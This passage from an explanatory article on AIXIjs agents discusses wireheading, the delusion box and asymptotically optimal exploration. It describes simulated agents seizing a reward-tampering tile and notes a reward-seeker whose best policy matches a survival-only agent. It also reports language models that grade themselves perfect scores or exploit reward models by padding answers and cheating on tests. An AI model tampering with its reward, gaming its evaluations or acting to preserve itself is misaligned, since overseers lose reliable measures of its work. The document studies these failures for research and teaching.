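With M_loc, the entropy-seeking agents end up on the dispenser, which is also where the reward is. Aslanides therefore asked whether they might collect more reward than AIξ by accident. They collected much more, with all the agents using the same prior, discount factor, horizon and number of samples.

Aslanides expected AIξ's reward to be an upper limit for any agent with the same beliefs. He considers two explanations for why it wasn't, and believes neither. One is that the planner finds sources of entropy more easily than sources of reward. But when he gave AIξ 2,000 samples a turn, far more than the knowledge-seekers had, the result was similar. The other is a bug that affects only reward-seeking agents, which seems unlikely because the agents differ by one line of code. The thesis lists this as an open question, and the 2017 paper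 doesn't mention it.

A third possibility is that the upper limit doesn't apply here. AIξ is optimal on average over the hypotheses in its mixture, weighted by its prior. The thesis's runs all use one maze with the dispenser in one corner, and another agent can do better in a particular maze without contradicting the theory. The guarantee also assumes exact planning, whereas the search in these runs stops after six turns. Averaging over many dispenser locations would show whether this explains such a large gap. Until someone does that, a bug remains possible. A bug would matter beyond this experiment because AIξ is the baseline for most of the others.

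### The wireheading demo

The knowledge-seekers sit on the dispenser for a reason its designer didn't intend. Wireheading is a more serious version of the same problem. The word comes from 1950s experiments in which researchers wired electrodes into rats' brains to stimulate "reward" directly. In AI, it means that an agent gets maximal reward by altering its reward signal or its own percepts instead of doing the task.

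Aslanides's demo is an ordinary maze with one additional blue tile. If the agent steps on it, the reward in every later percept is the largest integer that JavaScript can handle safely, about 9 × 10^15. AIξ first searches for the dispenser as usual. When the blue tile comes within its planning horizon of six steps, the agent abandons the search and heads straight for the tile. The display then turns yellow and black. Every action now brings the maximum reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another and does nothing useful from then on.

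The result follows from a few premises. The agent maximises the reward number it receives, whatever that number was supposed to measure. One of its actions changes the number. Its model predicts the change correctly, its planner looks far enough ahead to find it, and the altered reward is larger than the unaltered one. The best possible six turns on a dispenser yield 600 points, and a single turn after the blue tile yields about 15 trillion times as much. Most of that size is unnecessary, since a guaranteed 100 points a turn would already beat a dispenser that averages 75.

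Aslanides supplied most of these premises by hand. The thesis describes the agent as modifying its own sensors, but *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) explains that in the code, the tile replaces the environment's routine for generating percepts. The paper also reports that the agent knows from the start what every tile is, except for the dispenser. The agent heads for the blue tile without ever having stepped on one, so its simulated mazes must already include the tile's effect, and it never has to discover that its reward signal can be tampered with. Mathematically, the blue tile is equivalent to a dispenser that gives very high reward wherever the agent goes, and using it counts as cheating only because of the designer's intentions.

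Majha and colleagues extended the demo to mazes ranging from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the blue tile, but those with a long enough horizon took it consistently. In other versions, the agents also took a tile that changes the function that assigns rewards, and one that makes every place look like a dispenser. For the dispenser version, Majha and colleagues computed the reward from what the agent sees, because an agent gains from falsifying its observations only if its reward depends on them.

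### The delusion box

The theory behind the demo dates from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), in which Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. On each turn, part of the agent's action is a short program that the box can use to rewrite the observation before the agent receives it.

A reward-seeking agent can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 every time. Let P be its belief that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

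P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The agent needs to be 67% sure that the box exists if honest work gives an average reward of 0.5, and 91% sure if it gives 0.9. The AIXIjs agent is certain about the blue tile, so it meets any such threshold.

An agent with a fixed goal also uses the box if the goal concerns its observations. An agent that gets utility from correct predictions uses it too, to feed itself a predictable sequence. Ring and Orseau argue that only the knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box consistently, because the box would cut it off from a world with more to learn. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence.

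Ring and Orseau's argument gives only limited support to the claim that knowledge-seeking agents avoid wireheading. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and the one about the knowledge-seeker assumes that the agent already knows its environment. Their knowledge-seeker also seeks improbable observations, so in a world with real randomness it would get stuck on a noise source, much as the other agents get stuck on the delusion box. The "Hooked on noise" demo shows this happening. The Kullback-Leibler agent avoids the noise problem, but it escapes wireheading because it doesn't pursue any task for its owner and so has none to neglect.

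Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeker with a delusion box now has unlimited reward and only its code to lose, so in a simplified case its best policy is the same as that of an agent built only to survive. This is more worrying than the demo, where Roger is harmless after he reaches the blue tile but nothing in the maze can switch him off.

### Learning what the reward stands for

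Another remedy is to score the state of the world instead of the reward signal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one alters its sensors to always report 1. If its utility depends on the actual board position, it gains nothing from altering its sensors. Everitt and Hutter also call this a utility agent, but they use the term more narrowly than AIXIjs, whose utility function u takes histories as input and may depend entirely on percepts.

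The drawback is that someone has to write the utility function. This is easy for chess and very hard for a goal such as making people happy, especially if the agent represents the world in a form that its designers can't read. Some utility functions also assign high utility to self-delusion itself. Majha and colleagues add that if an agent's reward depends on its beliefs about the world, the agent may have a reason to edit those beliefs.

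Everitt and Hutter propose that the agent treat reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, but this is not enough by itself. Suppose the chess program assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. It can manufacture evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy by losing on purpose and setting its sensor to report 1. It would then take the report as proof that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

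Their solution is a restriction on the agent's actions. The agent makes two predictions for each state: how likely it is to observe a given reward, and how likely the true utility is to equal that reward. It may take an action only if the two agree in every state that might result. A rigged sensor makes a report of 1 certain while the true utility remains in doubt, so the restriction rules it out. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of any permitted action is

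V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over states s and utility functions u

where B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and C(u) is the agent's present belief in u. The observed reward has dropped out, so falsifying it gains nothing. In the example, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral position. In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward. The restricted agent chose only among permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an honest signal.

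The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, whereas AIXIjs agents act for hundreds of turns. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the signal is accurate. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this, and what happens if the predictions agree only roughly. The restriction also doesn't exclude every delusion. In the chess example, it permits an action that fixes the sensor at 0, so the agent could still disable its sensor by accident. Everitt and Hutter call the result a tentative starting point, which seems right.

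### Trained models and safety teaching

Later work has found related behaviour in language models. In the experiments in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), two small models whose own grades determined their reward learned to give themselves perfect scores while neglecting the task. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes trained models that exploit the reward signal without altering it, by padding their answers or cheating on known test cases. The AIXIjs demo illustrates why a reward-maximising agent would tamper with its reward, but it isn't evidence about such models. Its agent explicitly plans to maximise reward and starts with a correct description of the tampering, and the demo can't show whether training gives a language model either of these features.

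The demo is better suited to teaching. A LessWrong post proposed using AIXIjs to build browser demos of AI risk, and pointed out that the wireheading and noise demos already exist. *AI Risk Demos* discusses a similar gridworld, in which an agent that pushes boxes can also squash another agent, and considers how much planning the first agent needs to discover the advantage of doing so. A teacher can make the same point with the blue tile by changing the planning horizon. With a short horizon, Roger may walk around the maze looking for the dispenser and seem well behaved, but with a longer one, the same agent with the same goal goes straight to the tile.

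## Agents that add exploration or act on one hypothesis

Knowledge-seeking agents explore well but ignore reward, and AIξ, which seeks reward, can stop exploring too soon. AIXIjs includes three more agents that differ from AIξ in how they explore or in which hypotheses they act on. BayesExp interrupts AIξ's behavior with bursts of knowledge-seeking. Thompson sampling and the minimum description length (MDL) agent each act as if a single hypothesis were true.

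### Doing well in the limit

No agent that starts out ignorant can match AIμ from the first turn, and the time it needs to learn depends on the environment. Theorists therefore ask whether it eventually does as well as possible. They look at the gap between the best value that any policy could achieve from the present history onwards and the value of the agent's own policy, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a model class if this gap closes in every environment in the class. "Closes" can mean three things:

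- Strong: with probability 1, the gap tends to zero.
- Weak: with probability 1, the average of the gap over all turns so far tends to zero.
- In mean: the expected gap at turn t tends to zero as t grows.

Tor Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Suppose an agent knows which of two levers is better but pulls the worse one on turns 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The share of turns on which it does this shrinks toward zero, so it is weakly optimal. It is not optimal in the strong sense or in mean, because it falls short of the optimum again on each of those turns. Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Aslanides and colleagues blur the distinction by putting the words "in mean" next to the time-average formula in their definition of weak optimality.

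Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal for all computable environments, but Orseau disproved this in 2010. As Aslanides states it, Orseau's theorem covers any agent that plans optimally in a Bayes mixture over a class containing every computable environment. For each such agent, there is an environment in which the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value stays at 1/2 from some turn on.

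*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how this happens. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown turn and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, 1/4 to its rewards starting at turn 0, and ever smaller probabilities to later starts. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the second action once at turn 0 is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Never testing it is worth 0.5, so the agent explores.

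Now suppose the agent tests the second action at turn 100 and gets nothing. It is then 102/103 sure that the action will never give a reward, so another test is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. The agent never tries again, and by the same arithmetic a failure at turn 9 would have been enough to stop it. If the action starts giving rewards at turn 200, the agent goes on collecting half of what it could have, even though it was right to stop given its beliefs.

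It is doubtful whether an agent should aim for asymptotic optimality at all. The criterion compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and in a trap no policy does better than any other. As Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), an agent that destroys itself on the first turn is therefore asymptotically optimal. Aslanides notes that where there may be traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into them. He advises taking the criterion "with a grain of salt". The 2017 survey nevertheless calls weak optimality the only non-trivial and non-subjective criterion known for general environments.

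### BayesExp

Lattimore's BayesExp starts from AIξ and adds exploration when there is enough to learn:

1. Calculate how much information the Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeker's policy would be expected to gain from here.
2. If the figure exceeds a threshold ε_t, follow that policy for one effective horizon, calculated with ε = ε_t.
3. Otherwise, take the action that AIξ would take.
4. Update the beliefs and repeat. The threshold falls towards zero as the agent ages.

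BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in general environments. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts of exploration become rarer. Whenever the agent is not exploring, its beliefs about the results of every course of action are already roughly correct. In the example with two actions, BayesExp would try the second action again each time the threshold fell below the small amount of information still to be gained from testing it.

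AIXIjs includes BayesExp, but neither the thesis nor the 2017 paper reports an experiment on it. With M_loc, BayesExp would differ from AIξ only during the search, because the agent has nothing left to learn after its first reward.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling takes its name from William Thompson, who proposed the idea in 1933. The version for general environments works as follows:

1. Draw one environment at random from the model class, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
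2. Act optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, updating all the weights after every percept.
3. Draw again.

Cohen and colleagues explain informally why this works. The weight of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and following the best policy. If a false hypothesis predicts an even better outcome, the agent will eventually draw that one too, test the prediction and find it wrong.

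Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, but Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that it is asymptotically optimal in mean. Aslanides states the theorem this way, while the 2017 survey and both papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the agent weakly optimal.

This guarantee did not help in the maze. In 50 runs with M_loc, Thompson sampling never found the dispenser before turn 50, and it earned much less than AIξ. When the agent draws an environment from M_loc, it is in effect guessing which tile holds the dispenser. It walks to that tile and waits there until it is due to draw again. A dispenser with a payout rate of 0.75 has only a 1 in 256 chance of giving nothing four turns in a row, so waiting longer is mostly wasted. According to Aslanides, the agent commits to each guess for 10 to 15 turns. AIξ moves on sooner, because each turn without a payout raises the probability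 it assigns to the dispenser being on an unvisited tile.

The planner causes a second problem when the guessed tile lies beyond the planning horizon. No simulated future then contains a reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one direction over another. A shorter horizon would reduce the waiting but put more tiles out of range, and Aslanides saw no good compromise.

The dilemma arises partly because the program uses one number for both how far ahead the agent plans and how long it keeps a guess. An agent that planned 15 turns ahead but made a new guess every four turns would avoid much of the problem, though it would not be the agent in the theorem, which keeps each guess for a full effective horizon. With the 299-turn horizon of the earlier example, that agent would spend an entire 200-turn run on its first guess.

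Thompson sampling needs much less compute because it simulates one environment at a time instead of the whole mixture. Aslanides and colleagues therefore also compared the agents by giving each 100 milliseconds per action instead of 600 samples. AIξ still did better, but by a smaller margin. They raised the planning horizon from six turns to ten in the same comparison, so it is unclear how much the equal time budget narrowed the gap.

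Thompson sampling did beat Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards and has no model of the environment. The version Aslanides tested took a random action on 5% of turns and started with high estimates so that untried actions looked attractive. Q-learning rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 turns.

Aslanides concludes that random exploration without a model is ineffective in this maze. This may be right, but the two agents differ in more than how they explore. The Thompson sampler starts with the positions of the walls, the number of dispensers and the payout rate. The Q-learner starts with none of this information and can't distinguish places that look alike, so it would probably have lost even with better exploration.

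### The MDL agent

The MDL agent follows Ockham's razor. In the thesis, it picks the simplest environment whose weight is above zero and acts optimally for it until it receives a percept to which that environment assigned zero probability. It then moves on to the next simplest.

This rule fails when there is any noise. In the standard maze, the simplest hypothesis is that the dispenser is on the starting tile. If that were true, the probability of t turns there without a reward would be 0.25^t, which soon becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so the agent stays in its corner for the whole run. Aslanides notes that it would eventually leave, once the number became too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Based on JavaScript's limits, I estimate that this would take over 500 turns.

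The 2017 paper gives a more forgiving rule. On every turn, the agent picks the environment ν that minimises

K(ν) − λ Σ log ν(e_k | h_k a_k), summed over the turns so far

K(ν) is the complexity of the environment ν, and the sum is the logarithm of the probability that ν assigned to the percepts received. The constant λ sets how much a bad fit counts. If λ is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, each unrewarded turn on the supposed dispenser worsens the hypothesis's score by 2 bits, while the scores of hypotheses that place the dispenser elsewhere don't change. A hypothesis that is 5 bits simpler than its nearest rival therefore falls behind on the third unrewarded turn.

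Aslanides and colleagues write that this choice converges to the true environment if the model class contains it. That can't be right for every class, because environments that differ only in places the agent never visits fit its experience equally well. Aslanides and colleagues credit the algorithm to Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper, whose agent also acts on the first hypothesis consistent with its observations. Unlike the MDL agent in AIXIjs, that agent adds bursts of exploration, and it is weakly optimal in deterministic computable environments.

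The thesis and the paper both report that the MDL agent clearly beat AIξ when the dispenser gave a reward every time. The paper describes λ as effectively zero in this test, so only an impossible percept counts against a hypothesis, as in the thesis's rule. Neither document includes a test of the forgiving rule in a noisy maze, where it would matter.

The win also depends on how Aslanides ranked the hypotheses. The environments in M_loc differ only in the dispenser's location, so they are about equally complex. Instead of ranking them by complexity, he ordered them left to right and top to bottom, beginning at the agent's starting corner. The true hypothesis happened to be among the first. AIξ, with equal weights on all tiles, went deeper into the maze and left some tiles near the start unchecked.

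Reading order is a poor measure of how close a tile is to the start. On a 10 by 10 grid, the far end of the top row comes tenth, and the tile directly below the start comes eleventh. With the dispenser in the bottom row, the MDL agent would have had to rule out nearly all the other open tiles first.

AIξ was a weak baseline here as well, because its short-sighted planner does worse with a reliable dispenser than with an unreliable one. The experiment shows the value of a lucky prior more than that of simplicity. As with the entropy-seeking agents' higher reward, outperforming AIξ in one maze does not contradict its optimality on average over all dispenser locations.

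### Inq

After BayesExp and Thompson sampling, it was still unknown whether any agent could be strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter had ruled this out for agents that never randomise. Randomness helps because an agent that explores with probability 1/t on turn t will explore infinitely often, even though the probability shrinks to zero.

Cohen and colleagues used this in the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each one the m-step plan that promises the most information. It includes expeditions that would have begun on earlier turns and would still be under way. It takes the next action of each expedition with probability

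min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain}

where η is a constant, and otherwise acts like AIξ. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It allows a one-step expedition a probability of at most 1/2, and each of the two current two-step expeditions at most 1/12. Inq doesn't commit to an expedition in advance, so completing a two-step one means choosing it twice in a row, with a chance of at most 1/144. An agent that locked itself into long expeditions would see its value plunge every time one began.

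Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that its effective horizon stays bounded over time. Geometric discounting meets this condition. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all these environments. Inq is incomputable, as any agent with this guarantee must be.

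The experiments tested an approximate version of Inq in a modified copy of AIXIjs, with the 2017 paper's payout rate, discount factor, sample budget and planning horizon, and 50 runs per agent. On 10 by 10 grids, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On 20 by 20 grids, Inq and BayesExp still performed about equally well, but Thompson sampling did worse, probably because more of its guesses were too far away for the planner to reach.

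These results are useful, especially because they fill the gap on BayesExp. But the reported comparison covers only agents with optimality guarantees, which leaves out AIξ. The earlier experiments found that Thompson sampling performed worse than AIξ on a 10 by 10 grid, so Inq and BayesExp may also perform worse than AIξ. Running all four agents on the same mazes would settle that.

### Exploration and ruin

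A year later, Cohen and the same two colleagues proved a formal version of the trap objection. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. They prove that, for any event, such as the agent's destruction, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed-length course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The result for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker, because opportunities may keep recurring as long as they become rare enough.

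The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it tries a dangerous one n times and then stops forever. There is a computable environment that matches the true one so far but gives maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent can't rule this environment out from its experience, and an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too, so it can't stop trying. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%.

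As a child, one of the survey's three co-authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, which means he didn't explore enough to be asymptotically optimal.

An agent that survives because destruction has become inaccessible is, in the paper's term, "incapacitated". The reasoning is that a capable agent in the real world could normally destroy itself, and would have to lose a great deal of ability before it couldn't. The label is debatable for an agent in a padded world, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. The theorem also gives no timescale for destruction or incapacitation, so an agent could do useful work for a long time before then. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all end up destroyed or incapacitated, even if there is a heaven. AIXI may avoid this by ceasing to explore, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable.

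They propose an agent with a different aim, Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that, with a bounded horizon, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor's judgement limits how safely Mentee explores.

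### A universal agent without a world model

All of these agents, including Mentee, learn a model of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, which instead predicts its own future reward directly. For each available action, it uses the whole history to predict the total discounted reward over the next H turns. It then takes the action with the highest expected total, or acts at random with a small fixed probability τ. The true total for a turn is known only H turns later, so AIQI keeps several predictors with staggered schedules, each learning only from completed totals.

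Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. This means that, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the optimal value eventually exceeds a chosen ε by no more than an amount that shrinks to zero. AIQI's random actions keep the gap from closing completely. For an ε of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their proof allows at most one random action in 10,000 turns.

The theorem needs a "grain of truth", which means that the predictors' hypotheses must include the correct one. This is hard to arrange because the correct prediction depends on how AIQI will behave, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee point to a known theoretical device, the reflective oracle, that resolves this circularity.

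AIQI also has a weakness that AIXI lacks. If AIXI learns from a history that another policy produced, it still ends up acting optimally whenever any policy could. AIQI instead learns how well each action turned out for the other policy. If that policy usually made mistakes after a good first move, AIQI will avoid the move, even though it could have played the rest correctly.

AIQI also faces the problem of ruin. It takes every action with at least some fixed probability on every turn, so if a fatal sequence of moves stays available, AIQI will eventually take it.

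Kim and Lee ran their experiments with code from another project, not AIXIjs. They compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, a three-card poker game and a 4 by 4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI did better on all three for the same computing time, largely because it doesn't have to plan by simulation. MC-AIXI-CTW can play these games optimally with far more computing time, so the experiments show an advantage for AIQI only when computing time is limited.
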